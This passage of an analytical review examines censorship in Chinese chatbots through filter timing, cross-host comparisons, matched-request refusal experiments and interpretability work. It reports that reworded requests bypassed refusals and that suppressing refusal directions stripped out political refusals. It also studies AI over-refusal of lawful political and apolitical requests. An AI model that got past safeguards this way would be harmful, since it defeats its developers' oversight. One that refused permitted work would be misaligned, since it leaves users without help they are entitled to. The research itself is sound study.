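If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question at the first stage, it did so in all five runs. Baidu almost never blocked questions at that stage.

Answer blocking was much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked the answer all five times in only 29 of those cases.

An unchanging filter could produce this pattern, because the model can answer the same question differently in each run. Suppose a filter blocks any answer that contains a certain name, and the model mentions that name half the time. The chance of at least one block in five runs is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%, but the chance of five blocks is about 3%. DeepSeek blocked its answer on who leads China in at least four of the five runs in every language, probably because it is hard to answer correctly without naming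 Xi.

Trained restrictions were also inconsistent. On average, questions that led to a trained refusal did so in about three runs out of five. DeepSeek's refusals used the same "helpful and harmless" sentence that R1 gave when asked about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one of its five answers called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four gave "lifestyle issues" as the official explanation and mentioned reports of an affair.

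Repeating a question is therefore an easy first check. If a service rejects it every time, a question filter is a likely cause, though a well-trained refusal can be just as consistent. The check may also work less well on newer services. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's service (Z.ai makes the GLM models) rejected every request containing 1,024 Wikipedia summaries, while Moonshot's filter occasionally let through a request it otherwise blocked.

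Timing can provide better evidence. In August 2025, police in the Chinese city of Jiangyou beat people protesting against the official response to a bullying case. Later that month, the China Media Project asked several chatbots about the police there. GLM and Kimi immediately declined to answer. DeepSeek began describing the protests, then its whole answer disappeared. Baidu's Ernie displayed what looked like a prepared statement that the claim of police beating people was inaccurate because police officers protect the public.

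The models are unlikely to have learned about these protests in training, so the companies had probably updated something outside the models. A general tendency to avoid discussing police violence could also lead a model to decline such questions, but it would not explain why DeepSeek's answer vanished or why Ernie gave a prepared one.

### The same model on different hosts

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's website with R1 on Amazon's cloud service. The researchers asked both, along with six other chatbots and models, 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China.

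The study converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its average distance from the other models' answers to the same question. It didn't judge which answers were correct. The average distance was 0.056 for DeepSeek's own service, 0.029 for the Amazon version, and between 0.026 and 0.029 for the other six. The units have no meaning by themselves, but the distance for DeepSeek's own service was about twice that of each of the others.

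An unusual writing style can also increase this distance, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum had two AI judges score each answer for evasion, refusal and slant. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek's own service typically scored six or seven points worse than the other models, while the Amazon version scored no worse than them. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, neither version of R1 differed significantly from the other models. A general difference in quality or style between the two versions would probably have appeared on these questions too.

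The comparison doesn't prove that a filter caused the difference, because DeepSeek's website may have used a different system prompt or a newer version of the model. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the scores measure distance from largely Western answers.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) also found a large difference between hosts. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions about company reports, all of which Kimi answered through an intermediary. An intermediary doesn't guarantee unfiltered answers, though. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, used one to query Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and got server errors in response to several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" Ko attributes the errors to a filter on the server, but without a test on another host, it's hard to know whose server the filter was on.

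### Downloaded models that still restrict answers

The Amazon result seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues, who found strong restrictions in R1 when it ran outside DeepSeek's service. Their collection of about 10,000 prompts includes only those that R1 restricted, so it can't show how common the restrictions are. But they also ran a fairer test, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every answer on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the answers on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

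*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1 as having both trained restrictions and filters in the official app. This would resolve part of the conflict, because the filters would explain why DeepSeek's service is stricter than a copy hosted elsewhere. It would not explain why Amazon's copy looked so ordinary, since that copy should have kept the trained restrictions.

Differences in the questions may explain some of the remaining gap. Naseh and colleagues took their subjects from articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum had an AI model write questions on ten broad themes, and those questions may have been milder. R1's trained restrictions also depend on the task. Naseh and colleagues saw none when they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles.

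Arbabi and Kerschbaum's scoring could also hide some restricted answers. Their judge score is a median, so nearly half of the Amazon version's answers could have been slanted without changing it. But the average distance was ordinary too, so such a large share is unlikely. The two teams may also have used copies with different settings. Asking both copies both sets of questions would show whether the questions or the copies caused the difference in results.

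Trained restrictions also vary widely between models from the same company. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, restricted only 13% of the prompts that R1 always restricted. QwQ-32B, a downloadable Alibaba model, refused just 13 of the roughly 10,000 prompts, but Naseh and colleagues found it much stricter on its official website, though they don't give a rate. Frank found that Qwen3-8B, another downloaded Alibaba model, restricted 74% of its answers to a different set of sensitive prompts.

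ChinaTalk's earlier *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* had already found that Qwen and Baichuan gave different answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing and running models, than on their platforms for Chinese users.

A developer can train a restriction into a model with few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model restricted its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores changed little. It also restricted more answers on other subjects that are sensitive in China. Some restrictions in a downloaded model may therefore be unintended side effects of training.

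### Whether a filter is a sign of censorship

American developers also use filters, so a filter that blocks an answer the model was willing to give is not in itself evidence of censorship. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused far more requests about biology than other models did. It attributes this to Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic introduced them with Opus 4 in May 2025, before the EU's duties on advanced models or California's SB 53 applied.

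Anthropic's 2026 models also show that one model can behave differently depending on its safeguards. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and said they are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A researcher comparing the two would find a large gap, much like the one between the two versions of R1, but few people would call it state censorship.

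The subject that triggers a filter is better evidence of state control than the filter's existence. Fear of biological weapons is a good reason to screen questions about viruses, but no comparable danger explains why Qwen removed the name of China's leader.

Spörer found the same pattern with questions that weren't political. Three DeepSeek models rejected the same five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. GLM 5 rejected questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Such blocks were rare, occurring in 18 of 23,736 attempts by Chinese models, but no model from outside China rejected any of the questions.

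A single blocked question can still give a misleading picture of a filter. Six of the questions Moonshot rejected were about the video game company Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. If Spörer had tested only Nintendo, the filter would have looked merely faulty.

A clear pattern in the subjects a chatbot filters is not always evidence of state control. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked Meta's chatbot 50 questions about Meta itself. Its answers were significantly more evasive or slanted than those of other models, while the open-weight version of the same model, Llama 4, answered normally. Meta's interest in its own reputation is enough to explain the difference.

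The evidence of state censorship is stronger for the Chinese filters because they cover subjects that China's rules require providers to screen for, such as subversion and separatism. Ablove and colleagues found working filters on these subjects in all five services. This doesn't show that an official asked for any particular block, and the large differences between the services suggest that the companies made many of the choices themselves.

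The study by Ablove and colleagues also doesn't show how much of the filtering is political, because they chose their questions to trigger censorship and didn't include a comparison set about weapons or fraud.

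## Experiments that change one feature of a request

Matched requests are identical except for one feature, such as the country named. Suppose a user asks for help with a petition in Beijing, then sends the same message with "Atlanta" in place of "Beijing". A model that refuses because the request involves a petition, or politics in general, should refuse both. If it refuses only the first, something about Beijing triggered the refusal.

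Pan and Xu compared models from companies that differ in many ways at once. Testing one model with matched requests, which differ in a single feature, keeps the training and filters the same. This is the strongest test that relies only on a chatbot's answers. It shows what triggers a refusal, but not why the developer or anyone else wanted it. It also relies on ordinary caution being the same whichever country a request names, which is only partly true.

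Some researchers match requests more loosely. Frank, for example, pairs the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, where American troops killed four students.

### Political and other harmful requests

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment with matched requests. They tested four American models, four Chinese ones, and two small open-weight models, one from each country. They first asked whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular or harmful requests of every kind.

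One experiment gave Chinese and American models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and persecuting ethnic groups, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as hacking and harassment. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The Chinese models refused 100% of the non-political requests and the American models 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap on political requests was 18.4 points larger than the gap on non-political ones.

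This is weak evidence that the Chinese models treat politics differently. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 24% of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The result also depends on two American models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refused only 20.7% of the political requests, and GPT-4o, which refused 60.3%. Without them the difference nearly disappears (−0.9 points), because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused political requests about as often as the Chinese models did.

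Even a firm result would have been hard to interpret. The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so any extra general caution could raise refusals only among the political requests. Refusing to help rig an election is also weak evidence of censorship, because the refusal hinders authoritarian rule.

### The same request in three places

For the matched experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with peaceful, lawful political activity. The requests cover 18 topics, including pensions, election rules and online speech. Each comes in three versions that differ only in the names of the cities and the government. For example, one request asks for help with a petition about election procedures, and its versions name Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, and two invented towns, Kingsport and Fairhaven. The invented towns show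 whether models react to place names in general.

| Models | Refusals, set in China | Refusals, set abroad | Refusals, set in invented places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country. They refused requests about foreign and invented places at almost the same rate, so a place name alone doesn't explain the gap. AI reviewers classified the answers, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for other countries.

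Kimi's different answers about petitions in Canadian and Chinese cities come from this experiment. Kimi deflected when asked about the Chinese cities, but Liu and colleagues count that answer as a refusal because it provides no help. Their refusal rates therefore include the most obvious deflections.

The individual Chinese models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Refusals, set in China | Refusals, set abroad | Increase when the request involves organising |
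|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |

Doubao produced nearly two-thirds of the refusals of requests set abroad. It seems cautious about political activity everywhere, and somewhat more so about China. DeepSeek and Kimi are better examples of a restriction that depends on the country.

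### Organising and writing

The 216 requests fall into two halves that differ in collective-action potential, which is how far a request helps people organise. Half are for help bringing people together, for example by recruiting residents for a strike or a boycott. The other half are for help with an article or report that the user researches and writes alone.

The distinction comes from research on Chinese social media. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that could help people mobilise. If chatbots follow the same priorities, they should refuse to help organise even a rally in favour of the government.

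Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to write in support of the government and 53.7% of requests to organise in support of it. For requests opposing the government, the rates were 41.7% for writing and 65.7% for organising. On average, organising added 27 percentage points to the refusal rate and opposing the government added 15. A restriction aimed only at dissent would not have blocked so many requests supporting the government.

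To check whether the models refuse requests about organising of any kind, Liu and colleagues added 12 apolitical requests about activities such as a blood drive, a garden clean-up and a yoga meeting. Organising raised refusals of these requests by only 8 percentage points, or two answers out of 24. But this control is small, and only 4 of the 12 requests were set in China. The difference between the political and apolitical effects is statistically significant when the analysis allows for variation between topics (p = 0.037), but not when it allows for variation between the four models (p = 0.26).

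The evidence on organising is also weaker than the evidence on countries for two other reasons. Changing an organising request into a writing request replaces most of the sentence, whereas changing the country replaces a few words. And DeepSeek didn't follow the average pattern, refusing both kinds of request about equally often. Its refusals seem to depend on China being the subject, whatever the user wants to do.

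The 41.7% refusal rate for written criticism doesn't fit the theory well either. These users wanted to publish their own opinions, which Chinese censors often tolerated on social media. Refusing such requests is the kind of over-restriction that unequal penalties would encourage.

### Asking for a label instead of help

The models might refuse written criticism because they can't distinguish it from organising. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked only whether each request involved organising people.

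DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the writing requests and 99.8% of the organising requests, so an inability to tell the two apart does not explain their refusals. In the main experiment, they refused about a fifth of the requests that they labelled as not involving organising. DeepSeek refused 35% of them, Qwen 18% and Kimi 8%. These figures are approximate because they combine labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English.

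This doesn't show that the companies meant to restrict criticism. A model may recognise a distinction when asked about it and still have learned to refuse requests regardless of it. Spillover from safety tuning could produce such refusals.

Doubao refused even to label 62 of the requests, 61 of which concerned political organising in China. It labelled all the apolitical requests. A label gives an organiser no practical help, so the subject seems to have triggered these refusals. Either training or a filter could be responsible.

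### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising barely changed, at about 29 points. The gap between China and other countries fell from 62 points to 18.

In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests were hedged or evasive and gave at most part of the help, compared with 2% in English. These answers are a less visible form of restriction, and counting them as failures to help widens the gap between the languages to 32 points.

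Even the wider gap is only about half the size of the English one. This is odd if the restriction is meant for people in China, most of whom write in Chinese. Perhaps the models are more reluctant to discuss politics in Chinese whichever country the request is set in, which would narrow the difference between countries. The Chinese-language results are also preliminary, because disagreements between the AI reviewers still need to be resolved.

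Yang and colleagues found a similar shift in their picture tests. All nine models, including the two non-Chinese ones, gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese than in English, by 3 to 26 points, while the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese. Post-training by Chinese companies therefore can't be the only cause. Chinese-language training text is a plausible alternative.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues reworded requests that chatbots had openly refused, and in many cases the chatbots no longer refused.

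### Ordinary caution can depend on the country

The country named in a request can change a model's answer even when no government is involved. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave three American models 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay arguing that some group should not hold important jobs in tech firms. They tried each request with 41 different groups, including 21 nationalities.

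All three models refused more often when the target was Mexicans than when it was Americans, Canadians or French people. GPT-4o also had high refusal rates for Chinese and Iranian people. Safety tuning that focuses on groups that often face prejudice is a more likely reason than government pressure, since it is hard to think of a government that would have demanded this pattern.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found an even larger difference in Llama 3.1 8B, a small American model. They asked about people with a current or past mental illness, in situations such as renting out a room or arranging childcare. When they asked how the model would feel, Llama refused 43 of 60 requests if the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 if the person was American. When they asked what action to take, it refused 58 and 33. Small models from Google and Mistral refused none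 of the requests.

Kashif and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Their first search missed 20 North Korean refusals because Llama's replies used curly apostrophes. If they had not corrected this, the second set of requests would have shown almost no difference between the nationalities.

A gap between countries is therefore not enough to show state influence. Researchers also need to know how large the gap is in models the suspected government doesn't regulate.

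### Could the models be protecting the user?

Comparison with the American models in the matched experiment raises the hardest objection to a censorship explanation. These models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, none set abroad and only one of the 288 set in invented towns. Chinese rules don't obviously bind American companies, but these developers may have trained their models not to help users do things that could send them to prison, and Chinese developers could have done the same.

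This objection also challenges the idea that the requests are matched. Every request says the activity is lawful, but a demonstration in China needs police permission, and China's constitution has not guaranteed a right to strike since 1982. Changing "Lisbon" to "Qingdao" changes the danger of the activity and perhaps its legality.

The American models refused requests roughly as they would if their developers had trained them to avoid exposing users to arrest. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that, when the request was set in China, these models refused about 45% of requests to organise but at most 2 of the 144 requests to write something alone. They also refused organisers who opposed the government more often than organisers who supported it.

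The Chinese models, by contrast, refused 248 of the 288 requests set in China. Only 144 of the 288 involved organising, so the models must have refused at least 104 (72%) of the 144 requests to write alone.

Some of those writers supported the government. The 288 requests fall into four groups of 72: organising for the government, organising against it, writing against it and writing for it. Refusing every request in the first three groups would account for only 216 refusals, so the models must also have refused at least 32 of the 72 requests to write in support of the Chinese government, even though an article praising its minimum-wage policy, for example, is unlikely to put anyone in danger.

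User protection may still explain part of the gap. If it affected Chinese and American models equally, it would account for about 23 of the 62 points. The other 39 points look more like avoidance of Chinese politics as a subject, though the experiment can't show what causes it.

All the foreign countries in the experiment were democracies, such as France, Canada and Japan, so China was the only real place where the user would face serious repression. Adding Iran, Russia and Thailand would help separate the explanations. User protection would be more plausible if Chinese models refused as often for Tehran as for Beijing, but it would explain little if they helped in Tehran and not in Beijing. The Oversight Board has already found that models refuse more requests to criticize governments that punish criticism, so some of this caution extends beyond China.

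Researchers could also vary the user's country separately from the government that the request concerns. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 12 American and 12 Chinese models. Its requests involve gaining power or taking it from someone, for example by displacing a person at work. The user's country is in the system prompt, and the affected party's country is in the request.

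Across the 24 models combined, naming China instead of the United States in either position raised refusals, even in control requests that shift no power, such as one for a dark piece of fiction. In those control requests, each change raised the odds of refusal by 37%, which would turn a refusal rate of 25% into about 31%. The risk to a dissident's safety can't easily explain a refusal to write fiction, so the models seem to be slightly more likely to refuse requests that involve China in general.

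That wariness is far too small to explain the matched experiment, where refusals rose from 24.0% to 86.1%, multiplying the odds of refusal by about 20. But the two sets of requests are very different, and few of those in Martorell and colleagues' test resemble a protest against a government. Their results are better evidence that some country effect exists everywhere than of how large it should be for political organising.

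### Removing the request but keeping the topic

Yadav and colleagues kept the topics of a politically charged prompt but changed the request, testing whether a model could answer questions about those topics. They ran the test on seven models with 3,600 prompts, half of them based on tweets that X had removed or withheld.

Their score compares the refusal rate for the original prompts (Rr) with the rate for the topic questions (Rc):

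S = 1 − Rc / Rr

GPT-4o, for example, refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7.0% of the topic questions. Its score is the relative drop in its refusal rate, 1 − 7.0/37.4, or about 81%.

| Model | Refusals of original prompts | Refusals of topic questions | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
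| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a Llama model trained on R1's output) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

Yadav and colleagues interpret the change in refusals in two opposite ways. In their introduction, they suggest that a fall in refusals indicates censorship, because the political wording must have caused the original refusals. In their results, they treat the remaining refusals as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B therefore shows the most censorship of the seven models under the first interpretation and the least under the second.

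The first reading doesn't work, because the change removes the harmful request along with the political wording. A model that refuses to write propaganda against a minority but answers questions about that minority would get a high score, although ordinary safety tuning explains both responses. The second reading is more reasonable, because if a model won't even discuss a topic, the wording of the original request can't be the whole reason it refused.

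But this doesn't isolate censorship either. The topics are still political, and a model may avoid them because its developer wants to stay out of controversy. The test can also miss censorship, because a model that says "yes" to a general question about Tiananmen Square may still refuse the next one. Qwen, a Chinese model, refused fewer topic questions than GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence that it would answer questions about those topics.

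The score for Llama 3.1 8B is especially unreliable. Yadav and colleagues describe the model as one of the two that censor most actively, but 87% of its responses to the topic questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, and they excluded these responses when calculating its refusal rate. The model openly refused only 3.45% of all the topic questions. Using that figure raises its score from 58% to about 95%, close to the score of the model they consider least inclined to censor.

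Half of the prompts allow a rough comparison between countries. A DeepSeek model adapted prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects for the United States, France, Russia and other countries. The seven models refused the Chinese and Russian versions most and the American and French versions least. But because the DeepSeek model could also change the events and accusations, these versions are much less closely matched than the petition requests.

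### True claims that criticise China

A model that complies with few harmful requests can look well tuned for safety when it is partly avoiding politics. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. They counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim or made it more harmful.

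They then ran the same test with 50 uncontroversial facts (e.g. Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics) and 50 well-documented statements critical of China (e.g. its army violently suppressed the 1989 protests). The results below are for six of the 19 models.

| Model | Compliance, state-linked claims | Compliance, uncontroversial facts | Compliance, criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
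| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests about uncontroversial facts. It complied with 67% of those promoting the state-linked claims but only 18% of those critical of China. A safeguard against false or harmful claims would have produced roughly the opposite pattern. User protection is also a weaker explanation here than for the petitions, because none of these requests were for help organising anything.

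Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship accounts for part of the low compliance of Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. There is good evidence that the models avoid political topics, but it doesn't show that a government ordered them to. The description "low compliance" fits Kimi much better than DeepSeek, whose compliance rates for state-linked claims were similar to those of Google's and Meta's models. To measure how much political avoidance lowered Kimi's rate, one would need to know how many of the state-linked claims it rejected were about China.

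The two control sets do not contain matched requests, because a statement about Taiwan's independence is more contentious than one about the Olympics. Even a model with no particular restriction on China might comply less often with the Taiwan request. The three GPT-5.6 models dropped by 14 to 18 points, which is a rough estimate of this effect. An effect of that size would leave most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point drop unexplained. A closer test would use equally well-documented and contentious criticism of India, France or the United States.

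Moonshot's service for Kimi returned a content-filter error for 55 of the 200 requests critical of China, so a service filter caused roughly a third of Kimi's failures to comply. The other failures could come from training or from a filter that returns no error.

GLM 5.2 complied with requests involving criticism of China almost as often as with those involving uncontroversial facts, although its developer, Z.ai, works under the same Chinese rules as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

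## Studies of what happens inside the models

Liu and colleagues' matched requests show that naming China can trigger a refusal, but not how. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its response. If political and safety refusals depended on different computations, researchers could use these numbers to tell them apart even when their wording is identical.

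### How a concept can be a direction

A language model processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, the list has 4,096 numbers. They work like coordinates, so each question corresponds to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Suppose a model represented each prompt with only two numbers. If questions on sensitive subjects average (5, 2) and similar questions on neutral subjects average (1, 2), the direction for political sensitivity is the arrow from the neutral average to the sensitive one, (4, 0). If harmful requests average (1, 7) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the direction for harm is (0, 5). These directions are at right angles, so a prompt's numbers can change along one without changing along the other. If the harmful requests averaged (4, 6) instead, the direction for harm would be (3,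 4), which partly overlaps with the direction for political sensitivity.

Researchers measure the overlap between two arrows u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For (4, 0) and (3, 4) it is 12 / (4 × 5) = 0.6, an angle of about 53°. Two random arrows in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so unrelated concepts usually look perpendicular.

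These studies assume that models represent concepts as directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, call this a hypothesis, although their method relies on it. The best evidence for it is that strengthening or weakening a direction often changes a model's answers in the expected way.

### Why perfect detection proves little

Frank tested nine open-weight models from five developers. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB, and the other is Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. For the internal measurements, Frank used 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 control questions on other subjects. For the behavioural tests, Frank used a different set of 32 sensitive questions, with pairings such as Xinjiang with the US internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara.

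A simple classifier could perfectly separate the 24 sensitive questions from the controls in all nine models, at every layer Frank checked. This does not show that the models have a special detector for Chinese politics, because in Qwen3-8B the same kind of classifier also perfectly separated food from technology. It even scored 100% from the early layers onward after Frank shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels.

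With 48 questions and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect score was almost guaranteed, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can divide up to d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up. For example, a straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points aren't in a line.

Questions that the classifier has not seen are much harder to classify. When Frank held some questions back from training, classifiers trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100%. In the strictest version, the classifier was trained on five political subjects and tested on the sixth. At each model's best layer, it was right 94% to 100% of the time. The models therefore seem to represent something that the sensitive subjects have in common, not just the word "Tiananmen".

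The 94% to 100% range is somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. When scores are averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, Zhipu's GLM-4 drops from 95% to 79% and Phi-4-mini from 99% to 83%. Two of the six subjects, Hong Kong and COVID, also had only one sensitive question each.

Even a reliable score wouldn't show censorship, because a model also has to recognise a subject like Tiananmen to answer well about it. Phi-4-mini distinguishes these subjects about as well as the Chinese models do. Yi, a Chinese model that Frank examined separately, recognised political content but refused none of the English questions and only about 6% of the Chinese ones.

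### The angle between politics and safety

Frank then compared the direction for political sensitivity with a direction for harm, which came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on subjects such as fraud and violence. The cosines for five models were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
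| Phi-4-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

The two directions were nearly unrelated in four of the five models. In GLM's early layers they were only about 22° apart (a cosine of 0.93), which could mean that Zhipu reused its safety training for politics. But when Frank redefined the political direction with a broader and more provocative set of questions, the cosine in those layers fell to 0.16, or about 81°, with a margin of error that included zero. The close match in GLM therefore depends on the questions used to define the political direction.

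The result also depends on the number of question pairs. Yi's cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety requests and 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, far more than the 24 used to compute the political direction.

The test found the same apparent separation between censorship and safety tuning in Alibaba's Qwen and in Phi-4-mini, which comes from the American company Microsoft. The result therefore can't identify Chinese state control, and it isn't enough to conclude that Qwen has a separate censorship mechanism.

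The angle between the two directions may also not show whether political and safety refusals share a mechanism. Frank's political direction separates subjects that are sensitive in China from others, and the safety direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A history question has little in common with a request for help with fraud, so the two directions could be perpendicular even if both led to the same refusal mechanism. Qwen3-8B may be an example. Frank reports that suppressing its safety direction also weakened its political restrictions, despite the near-zero cosine, but treats this as a hypothesis. In one breakdown of the answers given after suppression, 35% were still political refusals.

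Other studies help show how large a cosine must be to be meaningful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for harm and for refusal, two closely related concepts, and found cosines at 76% to 97% of the attainable maximum. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, including refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

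Strengthening any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased its refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute this to internal features that all the kinds of refusal share. A wide angle between two directions therefore doesn't establish that they work through separate mechanisms.

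Evidence that a model refuses political requests and harmful requests through separate mechanisms would not establish censorship. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests also differ from refusals of harmful ones in the geometry of the model's internal representations. Those mistakes are a by-product of safety tuning and can occur without a political cause.

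### From recognising a subject to restricting the answer

Suppressing the political direction is a better test than measuring its angle, because it can show whether the direction affects the answer. When Frank suppressed it, refusals disappeared in all five models tested. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed the refusal rate by at most 8 percentage points. However, there were often few refusals to remove. The DeepSeek model, for example, had refused only 2 of 48 questions.

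Frank concludes that GLM, DeepSeek and Phi answered accurately after the political direction was removed. Human raters found a smaller change, with accurate answers rising from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive answers falling from six to four. Qwen3-8B got worse, describing the wrong event in 39% of its answers, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. This suggests that the direction carries knowledge about the subject as well as a signal to restrict it.

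A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), traced the steps between recognition and refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. It found a small component in the middle layers that helps to start the refusal, and many later components that strengthen it. The order was the same in all three models, although the study covered both political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. If the two kinds of refusal are organised in much the same way, researchers can't use that organisation to tell them apart.

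A larger model gives clearer evidence that political refusals can be separated from safety refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed almost all of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's political refusals, and the model still refused harmful requests.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily stop it from reframing answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), a study by a Taiwanese legislator, found that a Qwen model altered to stop refusing still affirmed Beijing's position on Taiwan.

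### Same recognition, different answers

Models that recognise a subject equally well can treat it very differently. Human reviewers labelled 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. An answer could have more than one label:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
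| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The most accurate model is Chinese. The American model, Phi, evaded 59% of the questions, but that figure is the least certain because the two reviewers agreed much less about evasion than about propaganda, where they agreed well, or refusals, where they agreed perfectly.

Frank also proposes a way to tell political censorship from safety tuning without access to a model's internals. Refusing a topic even when the question is neutral suggests censorship, while refusing only provocative wordings suggests safety tuning. The behavioural questions had four levels of wording, from neutral to provocative. Chinese models that refused tended to refuse by topic, including the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Phi refused only the harsher wordings, such as a statement that Xi Jinping is an authoritarian dictator.

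The idea is promising, but safety tuning can also make a model refuse by topic. A well-tuned model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, however politely someone asks. Refusal by topic is therefore suspicious only when the facts are harmless, as they are for Tiananmen.

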